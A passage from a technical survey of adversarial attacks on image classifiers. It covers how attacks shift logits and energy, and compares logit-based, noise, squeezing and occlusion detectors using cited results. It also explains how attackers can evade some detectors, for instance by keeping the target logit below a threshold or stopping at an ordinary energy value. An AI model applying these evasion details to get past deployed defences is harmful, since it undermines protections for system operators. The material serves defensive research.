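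They first tried the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one example, the logits for the sum of two photographs had a correlation of 0.88 with the logits for one and 0.19 with the logits for the other. The network labeled the sum "wood rabbit", the same label it gave the photograph with the higher correlation. Among 1,000 pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs in 445 cases. In 96% of those cases, it was the photograph with the higher correlation. The correlation is therefore related to the network's prediction, even though it is calculated from all 1,000 logits.

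Zhang and colleagues then used a targeted universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to make the classifier label most images as a chosen class, here "sea lion". The logits for the attacked image had almost no correlation with those for the original photograph, but correlated with those for the perturbation alone. The attack's objective targeted only the sea lion logit, so the changes to the other logits were side effects.

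A targeted PGD perturbation made for one image gave the opposite result. The network still predicted the wrong class, but its logits for the attacked image mainly resembled those for the original photograph. When the network was given the perturbation alone, its logits bore little resemblance to those for the attacked image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms the target class's features only in combination with the image.

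When there are many classes, an attack can change the label while leaving the logit vector nearly the same. Suppose the true class has a logit of 15, the target class has a logit of 0, and the logits of all other classes, the bystanders, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An attack swaps the true and target logits and leaves the rest alone. The correlation between the vectors before and after is about 0.95 with 1,000 classes, but about 0.04 with ten. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a high correlation with the original image's logits therefore mainly shows that the bystander logits have kept their pattern.

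This suggests that a targeted attack on a single image need not rearrange hundreds of logits, whereas a universal one does. The evidence is limited because the main plots use one photograph and one target class. A printed patch meant to work in many scenes is similar to a universal perturbation, so it may also dominate the logit vector. However, the universal perturbations in these experiments covered the whole image, so the result may not apply to a small patch.

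### Leaps from one class mean to another

The previous section used an idealized classifier with ten evenly spaced weight vectors. Real networks can come close to this arrangement if training continues long after they have learned to label every training image correctly. In this process, called neural collapse, the feature vectors of each class gather around their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and as far apart as possible, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with them.

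Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested how attacks change this arrangement. They trained VGG and ResNet18 networks for 400 epochs, or passes through the training images, and attacked CIFAR-10 training images with ten steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. In the targeted attacks, each class's target was the next class, so every class was the target equally often. All the attacks succeeded.

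The attacked images' features ended up close to the direction of the target class's mean, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". Untargeted attacks also moved the features close to the mean of the wrong class that the classifier predicted, although these attacks only have to move features away from the true label. In both cases the features were less tightly clustered than those of clean images, and their average length varied from class to class.

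That variation in length could connect these results with the energy measurements. Suppose the ten weight vectors have length 1 and an image's features have length 9 and point exactly along the true label's weights. The true label's logit is then 9 and every other logit is −1. The table shows the result of moving the features to the target's direction, for different final lengths.

| | Before | Length 6 after | Length 9 after | Length 12 after |
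|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 9 | −0.67 | −1 | −1.33 |
| Target | −1 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Each of the other eight | −1 | −0.67 | −1 | −1.33 |
| Energy | −9.00 | −6.01 | −9.00 | −12.00 |

In all three cases, the true label's logit falls by about 10, and the logits of classes other than the true label and the newly predicted class move by at most a third of a point, much as Xuan and colleagues describe. A small rise in the newly predicted class's logit raises the energy, as APGD-T did, and a large rise lowers it, as untargeted PGD did. This may explain why the two attacks differ, but Su and colleagues found that the size of the rise varies, not that targeted attacks consistently make it smaller.

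The arrangement is also much less exact on images outside the training set, so bystander logits should vary more there. Earlier layers give different results from the last one. Su and colleagues built simple classifiers that assign an image to the nearest class mean in a given layer, and in early layers these still labelled roughly 40% of attacked images correctly.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

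Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, changes both the network's logits on clean images and how an attack moves them. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared standard ResNet-18 networks with adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks averaged 94.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained networks averaged 74.0% and 41.5%.

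The adversarially trained networks had lower maximum logits and smaller logit gaps, the gap being the difference between the two highest logits. Many gaps were close to zero and few exceeded 5. A smaller gap might seem to make an attack easier, since the attacker has less ground to cover. Shafahi and colleagues explain why it need not. Under the linear approximation, the smallest change per pixel that makes a rival overtake the true label is

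ε = (z_true − z_rival) / ‖∇z_true − ∇z_rival‖₁

The denominator is the sum of how strongly each pixel can change the gap. Suppose adversarial training cuts the gap from 10 to 2 and the denominator from 1,000 to 50. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the attacker must then change each pixel by 0.04 instead of 0.01, or about 10/255 instead of 2.5/255. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST shrank gradients far more than gaps, and that training on stronger attacks shrank the logits further.

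Within one adversarially trained network, however, Seguin and colleagues found that images with larger gaps were much more likely to survive an attack. In standard networks, the gap did not predict survival, since practically no image survived.

Attacks also change the energy less in networks that resist them better. Mirza and colleagues compared eight adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 49% to 71%. As this accuracy rose, the difference in energy between original and attacked images tended towards zero.

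During adversarial training, attacks still lower the true label's logit. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports this throughout 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, with each weight update partly reversing the drop. Energy changes less predictably. In Mirza and colleagues' 2025 experiments, attacked and original training images had similar energies until the network began to overfit, that is, kept improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. The attacked training images then had higher energy than the originals, even though the attacks were untargeted. The rule that untargeted attacks lower energy therefore seems to apply only to standard networks.

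Su and colleagues found a matching change in the features after standard adversarial training. Each class had the same mean features on clean and attacked training images, so attacks no longer moved the features from one class to another. TRADES, a training method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, produced resistant networks without the evenly spaced arrangement, so resistance does not require it.

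Adversarial training could also make a class's typical logits a less useful baseline. Seguin and colleagues compared how networks ranked the ten classes for different images of the same class. The rankings varied more in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. A defender who compares an image's logits with those typical of the predicted class would have to allow for more normal variation.

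In the same study, a class's average logits also predicted the network's mistakes. When an untargeted attack succeeded, the network often chose the class with the second-highest average logit for images of the true class. A targeted attacker may choose a class much lower in that ranking. If the logits of the other classes stay typical of the true class, they may look more unusual alongside the target's high logit than they would after an untargeted attack.

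### How widely suppression spreads over labels

When a targeted attack gives the target label a large lead, all the other labels (nine on CIFAR-10, 999 on ImageNet) have usually fallen relative to it. The CIFAR-10 measurements suggest that the attack mainly lowers just one label, the true one, relative to the bystanders, which are the labels that are neither true nor target. The 99.69% figure and the leaps between class means both support this, although only the leaps come from an experiment with purely targeted attacks.

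The evidence from ImageNet is thinner. The correlation results suggest that the bystander logits largely keep their pattern when the attacker designs the perturbation for a single image, and lose it under a universal perturbation. Losing the pattern doesn't mean that all the bystander logits fall; relative to their own average, some must rise if others fall. The average raw logit rose in Li, Xie and colleagues' experiment, which is also hard to reconcile with a general fall in the other classes' logits, at least under untargeted PGD.

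The results may also depend on the type of network, since most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, usually end in a linear layer too, so the same arithmetic applies, but their features may overlap differently between classes. CLIP calculates its logits from the angle between an image's feature vector and a text vector for each class, and ignores the vectors' lengths. An attacker can therefore change CLIP's logits by turning the feature vector towards the target, but lengthening or shortening it changes neither the logits nor the energy.

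None of these experiments used an adversarial patch, so they don't test Li, Liu and colleagues' claim that a patch has to suppress a large group of labels. The closest comparison is the universal perturbations, which changed the whole logit vector.

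## The view that a single logit vector reveals the attack

The measurements so far compare one image's logits before and after an attack. A defender has only the logits of the image that arrives, but some researchers think those are enough to reveal an attack.

A logit detector doesn't require retraining the classifier, and it uses logits that the classifier has already calculated. Detectors that rerun the classifier on altered copies of the image need more computing. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested one with six alterations, which took 8 to 15 times as much computing as reading the original output. A logit detector also doesn't need the image, which Li, Xie and colleagues point out is helpful when security rules prevent access to it. On ImageNet, the detector reads 1,000 logits instead of about 150,000 colour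 values.

### What softmax removes

A detector could read probabilities instead of logits. In exact arithmetic it would lose only the overall level of the logits, but rounding removes much more. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top class gets a probability of exactly 1 if its logit is about 17 above the second highest and the other classes are negligible, and any class whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest gets exactly 0.

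In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) call this the masking effect of softmax. They raised the "radio" logit of an arctic fox photograph on a ResNet-50 far beyond what the attack needed to succeed.

| Image | Prediction | Highest logit | Second-highest logit | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arctic fox | about 20 | about 5 | 0.99 |
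| Attacked | Radio | about 100 | about 10 | 1 |
| Attacked further | Radio | about 500 | about 12 | 1 |
| Attacked further still | Radio | about 4,000 | about 40 | 1 |

The last two images have identical probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, although the highest logit of one is eight times that of the other. No benign image's highest logit comes close to either. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) reports that this network's highest logit for any image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and its highest for "radio" was about 23.

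The 2018 paper also shows that a strong attack can look weak. If the attacker raises the logits of two classes together, for example to 300.4 and 300, softmax gives them probabilities of about 60% and 40%. A benign image that is ambiguous to the classifier could have the same probabilities. In the paper's experiments with such attacks, the images fooled a second network more often as the logits rose, but the confidence stayed near 60%.

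But logits in the thousands are probably not typical of attacks. In the 2018 experiments, the attacker could change the image by any amount as long as the pixel values stayed valid. Ozbulak and colleagues expected that penalizing large changes would not affect the logits, but a hard limit on those changes, such as 8/255, restricts how far an attacker can raise them.

### A ceiling on the winning logit

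The detector in the 2019 paper needs only one number per class. Ozbulak and colleagues collect the logits that correctly classified training images get for their own class. They then find the first quartile Q₁, which a quarter of these values fall below, and the third quartile Q₃, which a quarter exceed. The threshold for that class is

T = Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁)

The detector flags an image if its winning logit exceeds the threshold for the predicted class. The difference in brackets is the interquartile range. Statisticians use the same rule to mark outliers in box plots, usually setting k to 1.5, or to 3 for extreme outliers. The rule doesn't require the logits to follow a particular distribution, which is useful because their distribution varied greatly between classes and networks.

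Suppose, for illustration, that the quartiles for "radio" are 12 and 16, so the interquartile range is 4. With k = 1.5, the threshold is 16 + 1.5 × 4 = 22, and the detector wrongly flags the benign radio image, which has a logit of 23. With k = 3.9, the threshold is 31.6, so the detector accepts that image but still flags all three attacked versions of the fox.

On ResNet-50, the false positive rate was 0.7% at k = 1.5, 0.1% at k = 2 and 0.009% at k = 3. It reached zero at k = 3.9, and at k = 4.9 for a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers found these last two values using both the training and test images, so new benign images could still cause false alarms.

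It is less clear how many attacks the detector catches. The researchers made 500 attacked images for each class they tested, recorded the highest logit that any of them reached, and calculated how much of the range from zero to that maximum lay above the threshold. The result was 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10, and 75% to 89% for three ImageNet networks. These percentages are shares of a range of logits, although the researchers present them as the approximate share of attacks detected. If one attack reached a logit of 4,000 and the other 499 reached only 25, 99.2% of the range would lie above a threshold of 31.6, but the detector would catch only one of the 500 attacks.

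An attacker can stop raising the logit for "radio" at 25 and lose almost no confidence. If the runner-up's logit is 10 and the other 998 are 0, the probability of "radio" is still above 99.9999%. The detector therefore catches only attacks that keep raising the target logit far beyond what success requires. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 doesn't do this. A transfer attack does it only on the surrogate network, and the defender's network may give the same image an ordinary logit. Ozbulak and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them, and they propose the method as a first check that takes little computation, to be used before a more complex defence.

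### Detectors that learn from examples

A learned detector can use every logit and respond to unusually low values as well as high ones. Aigrain and Detyniecki built Introspection-Net, a small neural network with three layers of 128 neurons that takes the logit vector and estimates whether the classifier's prediction is right (1) or wrong (0). They trained it on the logits of 5,000 benign images and 700 examples of each of eight kinds of bad input. Three kinds came from the attacks FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. The other five were images that the classifier misread because a black square covered part of them, two kinds of random noise, and images from two unrelated collections.

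The table compares Introspection-Net with a simpler detector that uses only the highest softmax probability. It shows the percentage of bad inputs that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of correctly classified images (a false positive rate of 5%).

| Bad input | MNIST: softmax | MNIST: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 55.1 | 13.8 | 99.9 | 7.3 |
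| FGSM | 68.1 | 8.7 | 71.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 2.9 | 50.8 | 71.6 |
| Misread images with a black square | 35.4 | 35.8 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the softmax detector missed almost every BIM image, while Introspection-Net missed about one in 14. On DeepFool, the softmax detector did better. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the highest probability averages only 54%, and a softmax detector can easily detect such low values. Introspection-Net had the same information and more, since the probabilities can be calculated from the logits. It probably did worse because it had not learned to use that information from so few examples.

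Aigrain and Detyniecki say that one of the method's main drawbacks is that it needs attacked examples for training. They also tested it on the same attack methods they used in training, so the results don't show how well it would recognize a new attack.

Li, Xie and colleagues also tried to restore the right label. Their correction network takes an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits, passes them through 10,000 hidden neurons and outputs 1,000 corrected logits. They trained it on the logits of benign images 30% of the time and attacked images the rest of the time, always with the true label as the answer. It could therefore learn relations between classes, such as which other scores tend to be high or low when an attack makes the classifier miss a particular true label.

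They tested it on 1,000 images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. One of the attacks was the momentum iterative method (MIM), which resembles PGD but averages the gradient over successive steps. All values in the table are percentages.

| Attack | Benign images still correct, trained on this attack | Attacked images recovered, trained on this attack | Recovered, trained on PGD | Recovered, trained on DeepFool |
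|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 0.0 |
| MIM | 96.3 | 87.8 | 85.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepFool | 97.0 | 76.1 | 54.5 | 76.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.8 | 66.8 | 10.3 | 19.2 |

A defender could use this network as a detector by flagging every image whose label it changes. The PGD version would catch at least 75.4% of PGD attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. The Carlini-Wagner version would catch at least 66.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, but with a false positive rate of 17.2%.

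The last two columns suggest that the network learns the traces of particular attack methods rather than a pattern common to attacks in general. Training on PGD helped against MIM, a similar attack, but did little against Carlini-Wagner. Training on DeepFool recovered practically nothing from PGD or MIM.

Another result suggests that some of these traces may exist because the attacks were mainly untargeted. On DenseNet-121, accuracy on the full validation set was 74.5% for ordinary images, but 88.3% for images attacked with PGD and then corrected. Untargeted PGD uses the true label to calculate every step, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Li, Xie and colleagues compare the result to "label leaking", an effect that earlier researchers had found only with one-step attacks. A targeted attacker can work from the target label alone, so recovery rates might be lower for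 targeted attacks.

### Whether the other logits help

The largest logit alone is not enough to restore the correct label, because after a successful attack it belongs to the wrong class. Li, Xie and colleagues found that weighted sums of the logits were not enough either. Their two-layer network recovered the correct label for 75.4% of PGD-attacked images, while a single-layer version recovered it for 41.9%. Adding more hidden layers to the two-layer network made it worse.

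They then calculated how strongly each corrected logit depended on each original one. For the PGD version, the original logits of a few of the 1,000 classes strongly affected the correction on almost every image, whatever its true label, and "manhole cover" was especially influential. The researchers selected ten such "supporting classes". Lowering those ten logits by 20 almost always made the correction fail, even on images with little connection to any of the ten classes. The logits of bystander classes can therefore carry useful information about an attack, although only a small group of them was influential. The finding concerns recovering the label, which may require more information than detecting that an attack has happened.

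On MNIST, detection apparently required less than the full logit vector. Aigrain and Detyniecki plotted only the highest and lowest logit of each image, and these two numbers separated correctly classified digits fairly well from attacked and other bad inputs. They did not train a version of Introspection-Net on those two numbers alone, which would have shown how much the other eight logits added.

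Two logits are about as useful as the whole vector for detecting ordinary mistakes. Kalita and Singh measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen error, where 0.5 is chance. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the gap between the top two logits scored 0.874, and the highest softmax probability, which uses every logit, scored 0.876. The largest logit alone scored 0.804. Energy also uses every logit but scored only 0.784. It depends mostly on the largest logit, so it is a poor test of what the smaller ones can contribute.

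Out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing images unlike the training data, is an analogous problem. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, sorted each image's 1,000 logits by size and combined the largest with 100 others from selected ranks. At a false positive rate of 5%, this method missed 47.8% of unfamiliar images on average across six networks, compared with 54.5% for the largest logit alone and 56.4% for the energy score. Adding logits beyond a limited number made the results worse on almost every network.

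The useful ranks differed between networks. When Shijo and colleagues used all the logits, ResNet-50d did better if they subtracted the smaller logits from the largest, and MobileNetV3 did better if they added them. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) always subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest, because unfamiliar images tend to have a lower maximum and higher logits elsewhere. These results suggest that a well-chosen subset of logits can work better than either the largest logit alone or the full set. They may not apply to attacks, because unfamiliar images, unlike attacked ones, haven't been optimized to make a chosen class win. Sorting the logits by size also discards which class each one belongs to, and the correction network relies on that information.

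### Attack, error or unfamiliar image

In the MNIST study, misclassified and unfamiliar images also had low logits, so a detector that looks for low logits may be detecting errors or unfamiliar inputs in general, including attacks. Introspection-Net cannot distinguish among the eight kinds of bad input it detects, because they all had the same label in its training data.

Aigrain and Detyniecki answer that they set out to detect wrong predictions of every kind. The cause of an error matters little to someone who wants to discard unreliable predictions, but much more to someone who wants to count attacks or block the people responsible. Suppose the CIFAR-10 rates in the table apply to a million images, including 100 BIM attacks and 50,000 images that the classifier gets wrong without being attacked. Introspection-Net would flag about 93 of the attacks, 12,300 of the other errors and 47,500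 correctly classified images, so only about one alarm in 650 would come from an attack.

More recent measurements show that attacks and unfamiliar images can also move the scores in opposite directions. Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on images attacked with untargeted PGD and on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Here the AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a benign CIFAR-10 image as more normal than an attacked or unfamiliar one.

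| Attacked or unfamiliar images | AUROC of highest softmax probability | AUROC of energy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

An AUROC near zero means that the score separates the two groups well but ranks them the wrong way round. In this experiment, PGD made the classifier so confident in the wrong class that attacked images looked more normal than benign ones, so a detector built to find unusual images would have missed them. A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would reach an AUROC of about 0.98 at 8/255, though only 0.63 at 2/255. The same detector would score about 0.11 on the house numbers.

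Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) found the same difficulty in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*. They trained one detector on attacks, ordinary errors, corrupted images and unfamiliar images. It worked well except on PGD attacks, where the classifier's confidence averaged nearly 100%, compared with 80% for correctly classified ImageNet images. The other kinds of bad input mostly had lower confidence than correct images. They concluded that PGD needs its own detector.

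An attack can evade a defender who flags both unusually high and unusually low scores by producing a score in between. In the previous section's measurements, untargeted PGD lowered the energy sharply, while the targeted attack APGD-T raised it, which suggests that an attacker who stops at the right moment could end up with an ordinary value. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used targeted attacks designed to evade each score, and energy and the highest softmax probability each detected less than 3% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. Neither they nor Kalita and Singh retested Introspection-Net, the correction network or the interquartile thresholds.

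Attacks and ordinary errors look different inside a network. Gorbett and Blanchard tried to tell pairs of bad input types apart on CIFAR-10, such as FGSM attacks and ordinary errors. The highest softmax probability did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.68. A linear classifier using all ten probabilities and 2,048 features from the layer before the logits scored between 0.94 and 1.00. A detector that reads only the logits doesn't have those 2,048 features, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten logits are enough to separate an attack from a mistake.

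## The view that the logits' reaction to a disturbance reveals the attack

A detector that uses a single logit vector has to compare it with the logits of other images. A defender can get a closer comparison by disturbing the image slightly, running the classifier again and measuring how the logits change. If the attack depends on exact pixel values, even a crude disturbance may undo part of it, while a benign image's logits should hardly change.

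Roth and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea in 2019, using random noise as the disturbance. Other researchers have instead reduced the number of colours in an image, smoothed it, covered parts of it, or removed words from a text.

### The noise test

The test compares the predicted class t, which is the attacker's target if a targeted attack has succeeded, with every other class k. Adding noise η to an image x changes the log-odds between k and t by

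g(k) = [zₖ(x + η) − zₜ(x + η)] − [zₖ(x) − zₜ(x)]

A positive value means that class k has gained on the predicted class.

Benign images react to noise too, and some pairs of classes react more than others. Roth and colleagues therefore add noise to benign training images of class t and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the change for each k. They then standardize the change for the image under test, averaged over many noisy copies:

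s(k) = (average g(k) − μ) / σ

The test flags the image if s(k) reaches the threshold for at least one class k. To guess the true label, the defender can pick the class whose s(k) exceeds its threshold by the most.

After attack A, the cat photograph's logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for fox and 8 for toaster. Suppose noise changes them to 5.5, 2.9, 2.7 and 6.5 on average, and every threshold is 3. The usual changes in the table are also invented; in practice they would come from benign photographs of toasters.

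| Class k | Log-odds against toaster, before noise | After noise | Change | Usual change (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Score s(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −3 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 4.25 |
| dog | −5 | −3.6 | +1.4 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| fox | −6 | −3.8 | +2.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The cat score exceeds 3, so the test flags the image and suggests "cat", even though toaster still has the highest logit after the noise. Fox gained slightly more on toaster than cat did, but the fox log-odds vary more for real toasters, so the gain is less unusual. A real toaster photograph whose cat log-odds rose by 0.5 would score 0.5 and pass.

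The thresholds have to allow for the number of comparisons made for each image. On CIFAR-10 there are nine. If they were independent, a 1% false positive rate for each comparison would wrongly flag 8.6% of benign images. With the 999 comparisons on ImageNet, the same rate would flag nearly all benign images. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds so that the whole test had a false positive rate below 1% on held-out images. They describe the test as independent of the attack, which is slightly too strong, since the held-out images included attacked ones.

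They used three kinds of noise at several strengths, made 256 noisy copies for each combination and took a majority vote. Using only the best combination with fewer copies was about ten times faster and did not reduce performance much.

### Why noise should favour the true label

Developers usually want a classifier to ignore small amounts of noise, so adding noise to a benign image should leave its log-odds fairly stable. Roth and colleagues conjecture that an attack's perturbation overfits to one exact image. Adding noise to the attacked image gives the same pixels as adding the perturbation to a noisy copy of the original. The attacker optimized the perturbation for the clean original, so it should work less well on the noisy copy, where the cat's features are still present.

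This effect requires a nonlinear network, because zero-mean noise in a linear network would leave the average log-odds unchanged for both attacked and benign images. For a smooth network and small independent noise of variance v in each pixel, a standard expansion gives an average change of about v/2 times the sum of the log-odds' second derivatives. The test therefore responds to curvature, and it works if the target's lead over the true label forms a sharp peak or ridge at the attacked image, so that random noise shrinks the lead on average.

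Random noise mostly moves the image in directions perpendicular to the adversarial perturbation, so it rarely works by cancelling the perturbation. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and when the noise is as long as the perturbation, its component along the perturbation is typically only about 1.8% of that length.

Roth and colleagues plotted the true label's average probability over planes that contained the attack's perturbation and a random direction perpendicular to it. The attacked image lay in a narrow region, which they call an adversarial cone, where the true label had a low probability. The probability was higher on either side. Noise tends to move the image out through the sides of the cone, towards where the true label is more probable.

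The true label also has an advantage over other classes because the attacked image is still close to the original. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attacked image was about 13 times closer to its original than to the nearest other image. As Roth and colleagues added small to moderate noise, the true label's probability rose faster than that of any other class the network had not predicted, but it never became the highest. Reclassifying a noisy copy would therefore usually fail to restore the true label, so the test uses the change in the log-odds.

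Roth and colleagues found that attacked images lie farther from the nearest decision boundary than the originals do, at an average Euclidean distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This counts against the simpler explanation that attacked images react to a disturbance because they lie close to a boundary, where any disturbance has a large effect. Roth and colleagues could not explain why networks have adversarial cones, and they left open which kinds of network do.

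### Detection and correction rates

Roth and colleagues tested images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, at a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. These were the smallest limits at which almost every attack succeeded. All values in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Benign images flagged | Attacked images flagged | Accuracy on attacked images before correction | After correction |
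|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2 | 99.1 | 2.6 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4 | 93.8 | 14.5 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | 1.9 | 99.6 | 7.2 | not measured |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8 | 99.8 | 7.2 | not measured |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 6.1 | not measured |

The main result, 99% detection at a false positive rate of about 1%, holds for the ImageNet networks and the best CIFAR-10 network. The detection rate was about 94% to 95% for the two smaller CIFAR-10 networks. Correction reduced accuracy on benign images only slightly, from 96.2% to 96.0% for the WideResNet.

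To get these corrected accuracies, Roth and colleagues trained a small classifier for each predicted class on the standardized scores of PGD-attacked images, rather than just picking the class with the largest excess over its threshold. Correction worked less well on Carlini-Wagner attacks. On the 7-layer network, the test detected 91.6% of them with a false positive rate of 4.8%, but correction restored accuracy to only 77.9%, compared with 92.9% for PGD with a limit on Euclidean length.

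Detection rates barely changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps, so the test does not depend on the attacker stopping early. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect, but they also fooled the classifier less often. Roth and colleagues don't specify whether their main PGD attacks were targeted, so the table cannot show how much the choice of target matters. These attackers also did not try to evade the test, unlike those in Hosseini and colleagues' later experiments.

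### Squeezing, filtering and removing words

Two years earlier, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had proposed disturbances, called squeezers, that simplify the image instead of adding noise. One reduces the number of colour levels. Two others smooth the image, either by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours or by averaging similar patches. For each squeezer, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the softmax probabilities before and after squeezing. The score is the largest of these totals and ranges from 0 to 2.

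Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only benign images, aiming for a false positive rate below 5%. On CIFAR-10 this required a threshold of 1.14, so squeezing could move up to 57% of a benign image's probability to other classes without triggering an alarm. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the best combination of squeezers detected, based on about 50 images per attack.

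| Attack | Target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any wrong class | 20.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM | any wrong class | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | any wrong class | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| Jacobian-based saliency map | next class in the list | 83.7 | not tested |
| Jacobian-based saliency map | least likely class | 88.5 | not tested |
| Carlini-Wagner (Euclidean) | next class in the list | 100 | 91.5 |
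| Carlini-Wagner (Euclidean) | least likely class | 100 | 100 |

All the targeted attacks were easier to detect than the untargeted ones, but they also used different methods, so the target may not be the reason. With the same method, the detector caught attacks aimed at the least likely class at least as often as attacks aimed at the next class in the list, perhaps because reaching the least likely class takes a larger change in the log-odds, so squeezing has more to undo.

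Roth and colleagues' noise test detected 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, while squeezing detected 55%. They cite Xu and colleagues' suspicion that squeezing works better on smaller perturbations. Softmax may also hide part of the logits' reaction. If squeezing cuts the target logit's lead from 40 to 15, the log-odds change by 25, but the target's probability stays above 99.9999%, so the squeezing score is nearly zero.

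Xuan and colleagues applied the same idea to recovering the true label, using their purification filter as the disturbance. As in the noise test, the change in the logits was more informative than the logits after filtering. Unlike Roth and colleagues, they compared raw logit changes, so their method could choose a class only because its logit normally reacts strongly to filtering.

A defender cannot add faint noise to a sentence as they can to an image's pixel values, so text needs a different disturbance. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) presents a detector for attacks on text that uses how the logits vary when words are removed. An attack that swaps a few words for near-synonyms depends entirely on those words, so removing one can undo much of the attack.

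Suppose an attacker changes one word in a negative film review, and the logits become 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". If removing that word changes them to 1.5 and 2, the log-odds move by 2.5 towards the true label. The logits for a benign review could shift just as much if its classification depended entirely on a single word, such as "superb".

### Covering part of the image

In November 2025, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, proposed a detector that slides a dark square across the image and classifies every covered copy. For each copy, it calculates the entropy of the class probabilities, which is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The score is the average over all n positions of the square:

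H = (1/n) Σᵢ (−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j when the square is at position i. With ten classes, H lies between 0 and 3.32. The detector flags an image if its score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 by default.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their precision and recall for a 7-by-7-pixel square imply the following rates.

| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Benign images wrongly flagged |
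|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based saliency map | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| APGD | 82% | 32% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

Even these rates are optimistic, because the researchers tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to use one threshold for all of them. The detector also did worse with a less accurate classifier. With a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate, it classified 62% of images correctly in the PGD test, down from 76%.

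Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of attacked images to their closeness to decision boundaries. This explanation fits DeepFool and the saliency map attack, the two attacks their occlusion method detects best, because both stop once the label changes. It doesn't fit Roth and colleagues' PGD images, which were further from the nearest boundary than the originals, and the occlusion method is much weaker against PGD.

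The formula may also include entropy that occlusion did not cause, because it never subtracts the entropy of the uncovered image. In Aigrain and Detyniecki's experiments, the classifier's confidence in DeepFool images averaged 54%. If the classifier divided the rest of the probability among few classes, the entropy would be about 1 bit without any occlusion, which is ten times the default threshold.

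The score can also miss changes of label. If half the covered copies are classified as toaster and half as cat, each with 99.9% confidence, the average entropy is only about 0.01. Comparing the log-odds with and without the square would reveal these changes, and the defender could then standardize the log-odds changes for each pair of classes, as in the noise test.

### Deepfake detectors and compressed images

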